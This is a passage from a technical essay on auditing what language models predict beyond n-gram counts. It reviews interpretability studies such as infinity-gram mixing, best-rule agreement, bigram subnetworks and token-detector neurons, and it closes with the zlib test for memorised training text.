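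Compressed sizes can also exaggerate a language model's loss. An arithmetic coder rounds probabilities to whole units and must give every token at least one. SmolLM2 has 49,152 tokens, so if the coder has 65,536 units to distribute, these minimum shares take up 75% of them. This can add about two bits to a token that the model predicts confidently. When Tacconelli switched to finer units, the compressed size of *Alice* fell from 1.86 to 1.36 bits per byte. Adding up the model's losses directly avoids the problem.

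In *Micro-Diffusion Compression*, Tacconelli compares his count-based compressor, which reaches 1.75 bits per byte on Wikipedia, with Nacrith, which uses SmolLM2 and reaches 0.94. He concludes from the gap that world knowledge accounts for about 46% of the information that remains after his compression. That figure mostly reflects the choice of a fairly weak reference model, because PAQ reaches 1.27 without any pre-training, which closes 59% of the gap. Nacrith's own n-gram counts also contribute to the gap, and SmolLM2's training data almost certainly included Wikipedia.

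### What counts add to a trained network

Mixing a network's predictions with counts shows whether the network has missed any of the information in the counts. Liu and colleagues mixed their ∞-gram model with each of 14 neural networks. The table gives some of their results on test text, with the savings converted to bits.

| Network | Test text | Perplexity alone | Perplexity with counts | Saving (bits per token) |
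|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 117 million weights | Pile | 22.86 | 13.58 | 0.75 |
| GPT-2, 1.6 billion | Pile | 14.61 | 9.93 | 0.56 |
| GPT-J, 6.7 billion | Pile | 6.51 | 5.85 | 0.15 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | Pile | 5.83 | 5.06 | 0.20 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | Pile | 4.65 | 4.20 | 0.15 |
| SILO, 1.3 billion | Enron emails | 15.71 | 4.85 | 1.70 |

The paper's headline figure, a reduction in perplexity of up to 73%, comes from the last row. That percentage is measured relative to the gap between the original perplexity and one, which would be perfect prediction. The perplexity itself fell by 69%. SILO is an unusual case because its developers trained it only on permissively licensed text, while the counts came from the Pile, which includes a collection of Enron emails. Most of the reduction probably reflects text missing from SILO's training data.

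GPT-J is a better guide for an audit because it was trained on the Pile, the same text used for the counts. Mixing in the counts still saved 0.15 bits per token, so the network had not captured everything in its training text. Within each model family, the saving shrinks as networks grow, but counting over a larger corpus can offset this. When Liu and colleagues added 1.4 trillion tokens of other text to the counts, the saving for the largest Llama 2 model rose from 0.15 to 0.24 bits per token.

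Although the mixture had a lower loss, Liu and colleagues found in preliminary tests that it could make open-ended text generation worse, because the ∞-gram model occasionally predicts a completely irrelevant token and the text then goes off topic.

### Agreement on the next token

Liu and colleagues found that the ∞-gram model predicted human-written text with 47% accuracy, compared with only 29% for a 5-gram model. They tested on 50 documents from each part of the Pile's validation set, using up to 1,024 tokens from each document. A prediction counted as correct only if the model gave the actual next token a probability above one half. This rule probably penalises the 5-gram model more, because its short contexts have many possible continuations and even its best guess often has a probability below one half.

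The n-gram model's accuracy rose with the length of the match, to more than 75% when the effective n was 16 or more. It was good at completing long words such as *hippopotamus*, common phrases and names that had already begun. It was poor at predicting the first token of a name, which often requires knowing a fact. Of the tokens to which Llama 2 gave the lowest probabilities, the n-gram model still predicted more than 20% correctly, and about half when the corpus contained only one continuation.

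These figures measure agreement with human text. To study the networks' output, Liu and colleagues gave them the first 50 tokens of each document and had them generate the rest. Overall, the ∞-gram model agreed with the generated text about as often as with human text. When a network always chose its most likely token, its text had longer matches in the corpus than human text did, and larger networks had slightly longer matches than smaller ones.

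When the smallest Llama 2 model generated text with that method, agreement dropped sharply at effective n values of 20, 24, 28 and 32, although it should rise steadily with the length of the match. Liu and colleagues suspect the way the network encodes token positions, but they did not establish the cause.

### The best of several hundred rules

A more direct test compares the counts with the network's prediction at each position, whether or not that prediction is right. Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, did this with a large family of n-gram rules. Each rule takes up to seven tokens of context and treats each token in one of three ways:

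- Keep it, so that a match must have the same token in that place.
- Drop it, as if it had never been in the text.
- Marginalise over it, so that a match may have any token in that place.

Take the context "the tired dog". Keeping all three tokens gives the usual 4-gram prediction, based on what followed "the tired dog" in the training text. If the rule drops *tired*, it uses what followed "the dog". If it marginalises over *tired*, it combines what followed "the tired dog", "the brown dog", "the furry dog" and every other phrase of that form, which makes it a sparse context. In each case the probability of a token t is

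P(t) = (number of matches followed by t) / (number of matches)

Nguyen trained a network with 160 million weights on TinyStories, a collection of 480 million tokens of simple children's stories written by GPT-4, and took the counts from the same stories. At each position in about 22,000 tokens of unseen stories, he computed the prediction of every rule, several hundred in all, and picked the rule whose prediction was closest to the network's. He measured distance as half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. A distance of 0.3 means that 30% of the probability would have to move to turn one prediction into the other.

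The table shows how often the chosen rule and the network had the same top token, with the average distance in brackets. The Wikipedia results are for a network with 1.4 billion weights.

| Rules to choose from | TinyStories | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Keep, drop or marginalise | 78.0% (0.27) | 65.0% (0.39) |
| Keep or drop | 71.1% (0.34) | 58.3% (0.44) |
| Unbroken contexts of any length up to seven | 65.6% (0.38) | 52.8% (0.48) |
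| Plain backoff, no choice | 56.7% (0.47) | 43.9% (0.60) |

Picking the rule by the largest single difference in probability, instead of the sum, raises the best results to 78.9% and 67.7% (rounded to 79% and 68% in the paper's abstract). For comparison, the TinyStories network predicted the actual next token 69.6% of the time.

### How much of the agreement is hindsight

Nguyen chose each rule after seeing the network's prediction, so the result describes the prediction but could not have forecast it, as he acknowledges. The bottom two rows of the table show the effect of choosing afterwards. Both use only unbroken stretches of text just before the next token. Plain backoff always takes the longest stretch that occurs in the training data, while the row above it takes whichever length best fits the network's prediction. Choosing the length this way adds nine percentage points on both collections.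 Some of the increase may be real, since a network might well ignore distant tokens that don't help, but some is probably luck.

With enough rules, perfect agreement would be trivial. Nguyen gives the example of a set with one rule for each word in the vocabulary, where each rule predicts its word with certainty, so some rule would always match the network's top token. He argues that his rules are better than this because the distance between the network's probabilities and those of the closest rule also falls as he adds more rules. But adding rules can never increase that distance, so a fall is weak evidence unless one knows how large it would be by chance.

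Some of the chosen rules are also based on very few examples. In one Wikipedia passage that Nguyen prints, the best rule at one position matched only one place in the training data. Such a rule gives all its probability to one token, so a large collection of them starts to resemble the trivial set.

A control could estimate the agreement due to chance. It would keep the network's prediction at each position but take the rules from another position with the same last token, then pick the closest rule as before. Any agreement would come from common words, the shared last token and the freedom to choose among hundreds of rules. If this control reached 60% on TinyStories, only 18 of the 78 percentage points would depend on the rest of the context.

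In a stricter test, a program would choose the rule from the context alone, after learning from other stories which rules tend to fit. Nguyen reports neither test. Only the table's figures for plain backoff, 56.7% and 43.9%, don't rely on hindsight. A smoothed model such as Kneser-Ney might do better.

In another experiment, designed to reduce the role of chance, he trained the network five times on the same stories in different orders, then looked for a single rule that was close to all five predictions. Such a rule usually existed when the five predictions were similar, even for some contexts that were rare in the training data, but no single rule could fit them all when they differed. This suggests that an auditor with access to several training runs could set aside the predictions that vary between runs before trying to explain the rest.

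Network size made little difference to the best-rule agreement. On Wikipedia, agreement was 63.8% for a network with 160 million weights and 65.0% for one with 1.4 billion, even though the larger network predicted the text much better. But the larger network was further from the rules that use only one token of context and slightly closer to those that use up to seven.

### Variance explained, and the order of learning

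Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, avoided the problem of hindsight by fitting one formula to all of a network's predictions at once:

log P(network) ≈ a + b₁ log P(word frequency) + b₂ log P(5-gram) + b₃ × similarity

The similarity term measures how close a word is in meaning to the words before it. Michaelov and colleagues calculated it from fastText word vectors, which are lists of numbers that a small neural model learns from which words appear near each other. The term is less transparent than the other two because it can't be looked up in a table of counts.

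Michaelov and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,418 model instances with between 14 million and 12 billion weights. An instance is a network saved at one point in its training, so there are far fewer separate networks. The model counts on their conference poster add up to 81 training runs, with only one run for each size from a billion weights upwards.

The formula fit best early in training, when word frequency had its strongest influence, and then explained 86% to 98% of the variance in the log-probabilities, depending on the network. The fit later declined, most in the largest networks, whose benchmark scores were already rising. But after the first 32 training steps (or up to 128 for the two smallest networks), the formula always explained at least 50% of the variance. The results were almost the same on words that Michaelov and colleagues had not used to fit it.

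The 98% figure therefore describes networks that have learned little beyond which words are common. The 50% figure is more relevant to a finished model but is easy to overrate. Any two competent predictors will do well on many of the same words and badly on many of the same others, and 50% of the variance corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.71. By comparison, three small networks with different designs, trained on the same text, had correlations of at least 0.93 with each other from step 80 onwards.

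The choice of test words probably also helped the formula. Michaelov and colleagues used only words that were single tokens for every network, in sentences with no capital letters after the first word. This excluded most names and many rare words, which are often hard to predict from short contexts.

Their results also show the order in which networks learn statistics, parts of which earlier work had found. As Michaelov and colleagues recount, Chang and colleagues showed in 2024 that a GPT-2 model's probabilities first come to resemble word frequencies, then bigram probabilities, and so on up to at least 5-grams. In the same year, Belrose and colleagues found that the predictions of the Pythia research models move towards unigram and bigram predictions early in training and away from them later.

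Michaelov and colleagues found the same sequence in transformers and in two other designs, Mamba and RWKV. Nguyen found a similar pattern. As his network trained, it moved away from rules that use up to four tokens of context and kept moving closer to rules that use six or seven.

The early habits do not disappear completely. Michaelov and colleagues found that, even after accounting for 5-gram probabilities, models still gave frequent words higher probabilities than the formula's other terms would predict. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) reports that released Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia models all encode word frequencies along a single direction in their internal numbers. In the Pythia models, this encoding appeared within a few thousand training steps. The finding shows that word frequencies are available inside newer networks, but not how much they affect any given prediction.

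Jacobs and Grobol (2026), in *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, found that larger models depend less on short-range statistics. They compared how Pythia models and 5-gram scores ranked possible next words for 3,085 unfinished sentences. The correlation between the rankings was 0.57 for a model with 70 million weights and 0.44 for one with 2.8 billion. The 5-gram counts came from Wikipedia, while the models had trained on the Pile, so better-matched counts might raise both figures.

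One of the sentences was "He hated bees and feared encountering a". The third-ranked prediction of a model with 160 million weights was *new*, which often follows *a* but makes little sense here. The top five predictions of the model with 2.8 billion weights all fitted the subject, and included *swarm*, *colony* and what were probably the first parts of *hive* and *wasp*.

### Artificial languages with known answers

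Researchers also test networks on artificial languages whose true probabilities they set themselves. For *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?* (2024), Svete, Borenstein and colleagues generated 50,000 training strings from each of many random n-gram models. They then compared how closely transformers and count-based methods matched the true model, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence.

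In some of these languages, every context had its own arbitrary probabilities. In others, a shared formula produced the probabilities, so similar contexts had similar continuations. The table gives some of the average divergences (lower is better).

| Language | Number of symbols | Best count-based method | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6-gram, arbitrary | 8 | 3.0 | 67.1 |
| 6-gram, arbitrary | 16 | 50.4 | 86.4 |
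| 6-gram, shared formula | 16 | 3.1 | 3.7 |
| 12-gram, shared formula | 256 | 89.9 | 34.0 |

When the probabilities are arbitrary, a model can learn them only by recording each context separately, and counting does this well. A 6-gram language with eight symbols has 32,768 possible five-symbol contexts. With 16 symbols it has more than a million, and the counts become unreliable because most contexts occur too rarely. Transformers did much better when they could apply what they learned from one context to another, and they clearly beat counting in the largest languages.

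In real text, grammar is more like a shared formula, while a list of part numbers and prices is close to an arbitrary table. A reference model that includes the list could therefore predict it better than a language model does, giving a negative residual gain.

Transformers can also beat simple counting when they estimate the statistics from the text they are given. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) tested small two-layer transformers on sequences of five symbols, where each symbol depended on the previous two. The transformers came closer to the true probabilities than a method that adds a constant to every count. This does not contradict Svete and colleagues, because these transformers were trained on millions of sequences from the same family and could learn how best to combine short and long contexts, while the simple method used a fixed rule.

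A network may resemble an n-gram model more than the language it is learning. In *In-Context Language Learning* (2024), Akyürek, Wang and colleagues gave transformers 10 to 20 strings from a random artificial language that was new to them, and measured their predictions as they processed the strings. Each language came from a small machine with 4 to 12 internal states, and the ideal predictor would track the machine's state.

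Akyürek and colleagues used the same distance measure as Nguyen. The predictions of a 12-layer transformer were 0.21 from those of a 3-gram model built from the same strings, and 0.36 from the true probabilities. A two-layer transformer was closer to a 2-gram model (0.20) than to a 3-gram model (0.25). The closest match to the larger transformer, at 0.16, was a small network that took only n-gram frequencies as input and learned to combine them.

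This evidence is stronger than Nguyen's in one way, because nobody chose a different n-gram model for each prediction. It is also narrower, because the comparison covers only the first 100 symbols of each test and transformers trained on 2,500 examples. With so little text, the frequencies of short sequences may be the best available basis for prediction. Akyürek and colleagues also found that transformers with enough training predicted these languages more accurately than n-gram models did.

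### Which models the evidence covers

Most of these measurements come from small networks. Nguyen's largest has 1.4 billion weights, and the variance figures cover networks of up to 12 billion. The mixing experiments go up to 70 billion, but with Llama 2, which dates from 2023. Newer work has not extended this range. Jacobs and Grobol tested networks of up to 2.8 billion weights, and Magnusson and colleagues went up to about one billion when they found in 2026 that stored counts still help networks learn. *The Direction of Ignorance* includes newer model families, but it measures how they encode word frequency, not how much of their behaviour counts can explain.

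None of these studies reports loss, top-token agreement or variance explained for today's leading models, or compares a model before and after post-training, the additional training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Post-training changes the probabilities a model gives to possible continuations, so they are no longer simply estimates of what comes next in ordinary documents. The model's predictions could then match those based on counts more or less closely than before, and the match may differ between web text and the model's own answers.

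The trends with size suggest that a much larger model would match short n-grams less closely. The trend for longer contexts is harder to extrapolate, since the agreement Nguyen measured stayed almost level as his networks grew. An auditor of a current model could not assume that the 50% or 78% still holds and would have to measure both on that model, before and after post-training if possible.

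## Sorting the leftover predictions and tracing them in the network

A language model can do well on the tokens with the highest residual gain for very different reasons. It may have repeated a name from an earlier page, matched a verb to a distant subject, recalled the capital of Peru or added two numbers. An auditor can separate these cases by changing the context and seeing how the prediction changes. Researchers have also looked inside networks for the parts that reproduce simple counts, which raises the question of what the other parts do.

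### Removing errors one class at a time

An early version of this sorting used small recurrent networks, which read text one character at a time and carry a limited memory forward. In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015) trained such networks on *War and Peace* and counted a prediction as an error if the network gave the actual character a probability below 0.5. Their best network made 140,000 errors on about 330,000 characters of test text.

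They then removed the errors in stages with what they called oracles, idealised predictors that correct every mistake of one kind.

| Class, in order of removal | What the oracle corrected | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Short-range statistics | characters that at least one of nine n-gram models predicted | 18% |
| Recent repetition | later letters of words that had already appeared nearby | 6% |
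| Rare words | words that occurred at most five times in the training text | 9% |
| Word beginnings | characters after a space, quotation mark or line break | 37% |
| Punctuation and the rest | everything else | about 30% |

The n-gram oracle's 18% is generous because it had nine chances at each character, and Nguyen's best-rule figures are generous for the same reason. Karpathy and colleagues saw the 37% as a sign that the network had trouble predicting whole words. Much of that 37% is probably unavoidable, since Shannon's human subject also did worst at the beginnings of words.

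The 2015 list sorted a network's errors, and one class covered recently repeated text. In the sentence "Jon yelled at Mary but Mary couldn't hear him", a network that failed on the letters of the first *Mary* almost always failed on the second in the same way. Transformers copy such names easily, so these tokens now appear in an auditor's list, which contains what the network predicted well and a count-based model did not.

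Karpathy and colleagues also compared their best network, which had about 1.3 million weights, with one about 26 times smaller. The larger network made 44,000 fewer errors, 36,000 of which the n-gram oracle could have corrected. The extra weights had therefore mostly helped the network learn short-range statistics. They took this as some evidence that further progress might need new designs and not just larger networks. But a network with 1.3 million weights is too small to support conclusions about networks with billions.

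In another experiment, which is closer to an audit, they compared the network with a Kneser-Ney n-gram model that used 20 characters of context. The network was ahead by 0.17 bits per character on *War and Peace*. On Linux source code, they grouped closing braces by their distance from the matching opening brace. Within 20 characters, the network was only slightly ahead. Beyond that, the opening brace was outside the n-gram model's context, and the model's average probability for the closing brace stayed roughly constant. The network did much better at distances up to about 60 characters, after which its lead slowly shrank. Grouping tokens by distance directly measures one class of gain, without requiring any judgement about what the network "understands".

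### An order of removal for current models

For a current model, an auditor can collect all tokens with a residual gain above some threshold, such as two bits, and check the simplest explanations first. The table lists the classes of explanation in a workable order, with an invented example and a test for each.

| Class | Example (predicted token in italics) | Test |
|---|---|---|
| In-context copying | a contract clause that appears twice, word for word | Add a copying model to the reference. The gain should disappear. |
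| Repeated names | "The landlord thanked *Marta*", after a page about Marta | Change the name throughout the earlier text. The prediction should change with it. |
| Long-range agreement | "The keys to the old cabinet by the door *are*" | Shorten the context until *keys* is gone. The loss should rise. Then restore it and change *keys* to *key*. The prediction should become *is*. |
| Facts | "The capital of Peru is *Lima*" | Remove everything before the sentence. The loss should stay low. Then change *Peru* to *Kenya*. The prediction should become *Nairobi*. |
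| Calculation or inference | "2534 + 7261 = *9795*" | Change one number so that the new sum is absent from the corpus. The prediction should become the new answer. |

The copying model should use exact matches, like PAQ's match model, not Induction-Gram's fuzzy ones. If the copying model reduces a gain from eight bits to three, the auditor can credit five bits to copying and pass the other three to the next test.

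Cutting the first ten pages of a legal judgment from the context also removes the information that the text is a legal judgment, so the model's loss rises on many tokens that don't depend on any particular earlier word. Replacing the removed pages with pages from a similar judgment is a fairer test. The auditor can then look for the shortest stretch of original text that brings the loss to within, say, half a bit of its full-context value.

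The auditor gets the most specific evidence by changing one earlier word and comparing the probabilities of the two candidate tokens before and after. If *are* is eight times as likely as *is* after *keys*, and *is* is eight times as likely as *are* after *key*, the change has shifted the log ratio of their probabilities by six bits. Changing an unrelated word nearby, such as *old* to *new*, shows how much the ratio shifts when any word changes.

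*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) reports results for a pair of prompts of this kind on a network with 67 million weights. The network gave *her* a probability of 0.586 after "The princess lost" and *his* 0.512 after "The prince lost". The pair suggests that the prediction depends on the noun, but a trigram table could make the same distinction if its corpus contained both phrases. The auditor should therefore apply the test only to tokens that the reference predicted badly.

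The boundary between facts and calculation depends on the corpus. Many web pages contain "7 + 5 = 12", so a model could have memorised it. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) points out that memorisation becomes very inefficient for larger numbers. The auditor should search the corpus for both the original problem and the altered one, and try several alterations, because a model can get a single answer right by luck.

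Some gains will fit none of these classes. For example, predicting *crimson shoes* from phrases about red shoes takes one word of context and no calculation. Other gains come from the topic or style of the whole document. The auditor should report such tokens as unsorted, because using calculation as the default class would make it look much larger than it is.

### How the order changes the shares

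Many tokens pass more than one test, and the auditor counts each of these in whichever matching class is removed first. Suppose the residual gain on a document totals 100 bits, divided as follows.

| Tokens | Gain (bits) | Copying test | Name test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated phrases without names | 25 | passes | fails |
| A surname after a first name, as in "Marta *Lindqvist*" | 30 | passes | passes |
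| A name after new wording, as in "thanked *Marta*" | 15 | fails | passes |
| Everything else | 30 | fails | fails |

If the auditor removes copying first, copying accounts for 55% of the gain and names account for 15%. If the auditor removes names first, names account for 45% and copying for 25%. Both answers are valid because either exact copying or recognition of a repeated name would be enough to explain *Lindqvist*.

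The 30 bits in the last row are the same in both cases because, with yes-or-no tests, the order affects only how the classes share their overlap. An auditor can therefore report the overlap separately or give each class a range (25% to 55% for copying, 15% to 45% for names).

Karpathy and colleagues acknowledged the same problem and tried to remove the easiest errors first. If they had started with word beginnings, that class would have accounted for at least 37% of the errors, because the oracles applied before it could only remove errors from it.

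### Grouping tokens by their gradients

The classes above come from the auditor's ideas about language. Michaud and colleagues tried to derive the groups from the network instead. For each token, they calculated the gradient, which lists how much the loss on that token would change if each weight changed slightly. When two tokens have similar gradients, the same small adjustments to the weights would improve both predictions. This suggests, though it doesn't prove, that the network uses the same weights for both.

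They worked with the smallest Pythia model, which has 19 million weights apart from its embeddings (the tables that convert tokens to internal numbers and back). The procedure had four steps:

- Choose 10,000 tokens from the Pile on which the loss was below 0.14 bits.
- Leave out any token that completed a three-token sequence from earlier in the same context, since copying could explain it.
- Scale all the gradients to the same length and measure the angle between each pair.
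- Divide the tokens into 400 clusters with similar gradients.

In practice, the second step came first because tokens that copying could explain were very common and were hard to group in early trials. Michaud and colleagues describe their filter as not very comprehensive, and it would miss a name that recurs after different wording.

Many of the clusters made sense. Most clusters contained predictions of a single token, usually for a consistent reason, but one contained different numbers that each continued a numbered sequence. In a separate run on a model of children's stories, one cluster contained *time* after "Once upon a", and another contained nouns that had already appeared in the story.

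The method groups tokens by how the network seems to handle them, whether or not a table of counts could also predict them. Any such table would predict "Once upon a time", for example. For an audit, it would be better to select tokens by residual gain before clustering them. The audit would also have to drop the 0.14-bit limit on the language model's loss, which excludes a token with a loss of 12 bits under the reference and 5 under the language model, a gain of 7 bits.

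Cluster sizes are a poor substitute for the shares in the previous tables. Michaud and colleagues tested the method on an artificial problem that did not use tokens and consisted of 500 separate tasks with known frequencies. Examples of the same task had more similar gradients on average than examples of different tasks, but the cluster sizes did not reproduce the known frequencies.

The method also puts each token in exactly one cluster, as if the network used only one skill to predict it, which Michaud and colleagues consider unrealistic. When they followed individual tokens through Pythia models of increasing size, the loss on most of them fell at several sizes, which suggests that several skills contributed. They also found that the method needs too much computation for larger models.

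### Weights that reproduce bigram counts

If one part of a network produced its n-gram predictions, an auditor might hope to remove it and study the rest. *Bigram Subnetworks* (Chang and Bergen, 2025) looked for such a part in GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to about a billion weights.

They kept the trained weights fixed and gave each one a switch with a value between zero and one. A training procedure then adjusted the switches to minimise

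cross-entropy(bigram probabilities, network with switches) + λ × average switch value

Cross-entropy here is the average loss of the switched network when the next token follows the bigram probabilities. The second term penalises weights left on, so a larger λ gives a smaller subnetwork. As training continued, the procedure pushed every switch towards fully on or fully off. The embeddings had no switches, so they kept all their weights.

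When Chang and Bergen set all but the selected weights to zero, the network behaved much like a bigram model. In the billion-weight Pythia model, 1.4 million weights were enough, or 0.17% of those outside the embeddings. The subnetwork's losses correlated at 0.959 with those of a bigram model, compared with 0.632 for the complete network. In all the models, regardless of size, the correlation stopped improving at about 10 million selected weights.

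The selected weights were concentrated in the first layer, mostly in its feedforward part, which processes each position separately. This is a plausible place for bigram predictions, which need only the current token. By the end of training, though, about 18% of the subnetwork in the largest Pythia model was in attention layers, which move information between positions.

Removing the bigram subnetwork from the complete network sharply raised the loss, and the generated text repeated a single frequent token. Chang and Bergen also removed the same number of random weights, with the same distribution over the layers, and this had almost no effect. They then searched for the small set of weights that best preserved the complete network's predictions. This set was slightly larger than the bigram subnetwork, and removing it did about as much damage. The two sets shared 15 times as many weights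 as expected by chance.

The search can find bigram behaviour even in weights that were never trained. Chang and Bergen took a Pythia model with random weights, gave it the trained embeddings, and searched again. The best subnetwork reached a correlation of 0.986, compared with 0.987 in the trained network. This shows that the trained embeddings supply much of the information, so the removal results are stronger evidence than the high correlation that the selected weights matter. It does not show that a random network contains an equally small bigram subnetwork, because these searches had no penalty for size and typically kept about half the weights.

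### Neurons that respond to particular tokens

*Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) examines individual neurons, the units inside the feedforward layers, in Meta's OPT models, which have between 125 million and 66 billion weights. An inactive neuron in these models has a value of exactly zero, so it is easy to record which tokens activate each neuron.

Voita and colleagues called a neuron a token detector if at most five or so tokens accounted for at least 95% of its activity and it was active at least 95% of the time when one of them appeared. The largest model had 5,351 such neurons. Most responded to variants of one word, such as *weather* and *Weather* with and without a leading space. The detectors were a small minority of the model's neurons, which numbered more than 35,000 in each layer, but together they covered over 10,000 tokens.

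An active neuron adds a fixed direction to the network's internal numbers, which raises the scores of some next tokens and lowers those of others. The *weather* neuron raised the scores of *patterns* and *conditions*, much as a row in a bigram table would, but it also lowered the score of *weather* itself. More than 80% of the token detectors suppressed the token that had activated them. This suggests that they help to clear away the current token before the network predicts the next one, which a bigram table doesn't do.

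Voita and colleagues found similar results for sequences of two and three tokens, where the difference between large and small models was even greater. The detectors were spread over the first half of the network, and each layer's detectors responded to mostly different tokens. Chang and Bergen found their subnetwork mainly in the first layer. The two findings are compatible because a search that penalizes size finds a small set of weights that is enough for bigram predictions, and other weights may also contribute to them.

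The evidence from neurons is also weaker in that Voita and colleagues worked out a neuron's effect from its weights, without removing it to see how the predictions changed. Many newer models use neurons whose outputs are rarely exactly zero, so an auditor would have to choose a threshold for calling them active.

### Information that a network contains but does not use

A network may not use a bigram prediction even if someone can read it from the network's internal numbers. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested this difference in Qwen3-1.7B, a language model with 1.7 billion weights, using artificial sequences from hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model moves at random between a few hidden states, four in the main comparison, and emits a symbol at each step. The language model receives only the symbols.

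Dai and colleagues first trained a probe, a linear formula that estimates a chosen quantity from the network's internal numbers at one layer. The quantity could be a bigram prediction, for example, or the ideal estimate of the hidden state. They let the probe use only the few directions in which the internal numbers varied most, to keep it from picking up faint traces of the quantity.

Then they tested whether changing that information changed the output. They ran the network on one sequence, replaced some or all of a layer's internal numbers at the last position with those from a run on a different sequence, and checked whether the prediction changed to the one the other sequence implied. The least selective version replaced all the layer's numbers at that position, and the most selective made the smallest change that would alter the probe's reading.

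They compared two kinds of sequence. In the first, the latest symbol nearly identified the hidden state, so a bigram model was close to ideal. In the second, the symbols were noisy and the hidden state changed slowly, so a good predictor had to combine evidence from many symbols. The probe could easily recover the bigram prediction in both cases. Replacing that prediction steered the output well on the first kind of sequence but had essentially no effect on the second.

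The most effective quantity across both kinds was what Dai and colleagues call a soft n-gram. In the version they tested, each of the last four symbols contributes separately to the score of every possible next symbol, and these contributions adapt as the sequence goes on. This predictor uses the same amount of context as a five-gram model but does not need a separate count for every combination of four symbols. An auditor could therefore find that a network predicts better than a table of counts even if the network used only a short window.

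In OLMo-2-1B, another model they tested, a probe could accurately read the ideal estimate of the hidden state, but replacing even the complete set of numbers at the chosen position did not steer the prediction. This test is limited because later layers can still collect information from positions that the experimenters left alone. The sequences also had at most eight different symbols, so the results don't show which algorithm Qwen3 uses on English.

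### Whether the rest computes something deeper

The experiments don't support the inference that if one part of a network computes bigrams, the other parts must compute something deeper.

Removing the bigram subnetwork may make a model fail at tasks that have nothing to do with bigrams. Chang and Bergen found that the first layer changes the model's internal numbers from a form that resembles the current token to one that resembles the next token, and that the bigram subnetwork reproduces much of this change. Later layers were trained on the changed form, so without the subnetwork they receive input unlike anything they had in training. If a model could no longer add after the removal, this would not show that it had been adding with bigrams.

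Parts of a network can also change function during training. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, followed the attention heads of a small two-layer transformer. Attention heads bring in information from earlier positions. Several first-layer heads began by predicting simple short sequences (n-grams), then lost some of these patterns and came to support second-layer heads. One second-layer head closed brackets, and it depended on the first-layer heads when the brackets were nested. This long-range agreement therefore developed partly from heads that had earlier predicted n-grams.

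Chang and Bergen saw a possible sign of the same thing in a larger model. In the Pythia model with a billion weights, 500,000 weights could reproduce bigram losses with a correlation of 0.949 early in training, but only 0.919 at the end. They suggest that the network had begun to use some of those weights for subtler predictions.

Braun and colleagues found shared components within a single sentence. They divided their network's weights into about 10,000 active components and looked for those that mattered for predicting *her* after "The princess lost". One route carried the information that a princess is female to the next position. It used attention components that are active on nearly every token and generally look back at the previous one, which a trigram prediction also needs. Of the 150 components in their fuller account of the princess sentence, 95 also appeared at the same positions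 in the matching sentence about a prince, and there was no separate "gender part" that an auditor could have cut out cleanly.

The same work shows how a small subnetwork can mislead. With only six components switched on, the network gave *her* a probability of 0.895, higher than in the complete network. Braun and colleagues then searched for the most damaging combination of settings for the other components, each anywhere from off to fully on, and the probability fell below 0.0005. When the 150 components were protected from the search, it fell only to 0.443. They think the problem affects much of the research that finds subnetworks by switching off everything else. Their test is severe, and their own decomposition fails it if the search runs long enough. But the result is a good reason not to assume that the smallest set of weights that can produce a prediction is the set that normally produces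 it.

Compensation causes the opposite error. If two parts of the network can each supply the same prediction, removing either one changes little, and an auditor may wrongly conclude that neither matters. Chang and Bergen acknowledge that other weights might also be able to reproduce bigram predictions. Nothing in their models compensated well enough to keep the text coherent, but the remaining weights could still contain plenty of bigram information. An auditor could check by searching those weights for another bigram subnetwork.

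A more informative removal test would sort tokens by residual gain. The auditor would remove a suspected n-gram part and measure the rise in loss separately on tokens that the counts predict well and on each class of tokens with residual gain. If the part only handled n-grams, the loss would rise mostly on the tokens that the counts predict well. If the loss rises about equally everywhere, the part also supports the rest of the network, and removing it cannot isolate what the counts leave unexplained. The collapse into a single repeated token suggests that this would happen with the bigram subnetwork.

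## Auditing memorised text with compressors

A language model can have a low loss on a passage because it memorised the passage in training, or because any competent predictor would do well on it. An ordinary file compressor can help an auditor tell these cases apart.

### The zlib test

*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) divides a model's loss on a passage by the passage's size after compression with zlib, a library that uses the same method as gzip. Zlib replaces repeated strings with pointers to earlier copies and gives frequent characters short codes. It starts afresh on each passage, with no stored knowledge of English. A low ratio therefore means the model predicts the passage well even though the passage contains little repetition.

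Suppose a model has a loss of 60 bits on each of two 240-character passages. The first repeats "I love you." twenty times, and the second is a random hexadecimal key.

| Passage | Model's loss (bits) | Size under zlib (bits) | Ratio | Residual gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sentence | 60 | 176 | 0.34 | 116 |
| Random key | 60 | about 1,200 | 0.05 | about 1,140 |

The repeated sentence is easy to predict after the first few copies, and zlib stores it in 22 bytes. The key is random, so its earlier characters don't help predict the later ones. Each character has 16 equally likely values and carries four bits, so the whole key carries 960 bits. A model's probabilities for all 2⁹⁶⁰ possible keys sum to one, so at most 2⁶⁰ keys can have a loss of 60 bits or less. The chance that a random key is among them is at most 2⁻⁹⁰⁰. The model must have seen this key in its training data or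 earlier in its context, and the auditor can check the context.

The argument only works for text that is random. The digits of π are not, but zlib compresses them no better than random digits. GPT-2 produced 824 of them when Carlini and colleagues gave it a helpful prompt. It had presumably memorised them, but they are public information.

Carlini and colleagues divided the average loss per token by the total compressed size. This caused no problem because all their samples had 256 tokens. If passages differ in length, this ratio makes the longer ones look more suspicious, so an auditor should divide total loss by total compressed size.

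### What the test found in GPT-2

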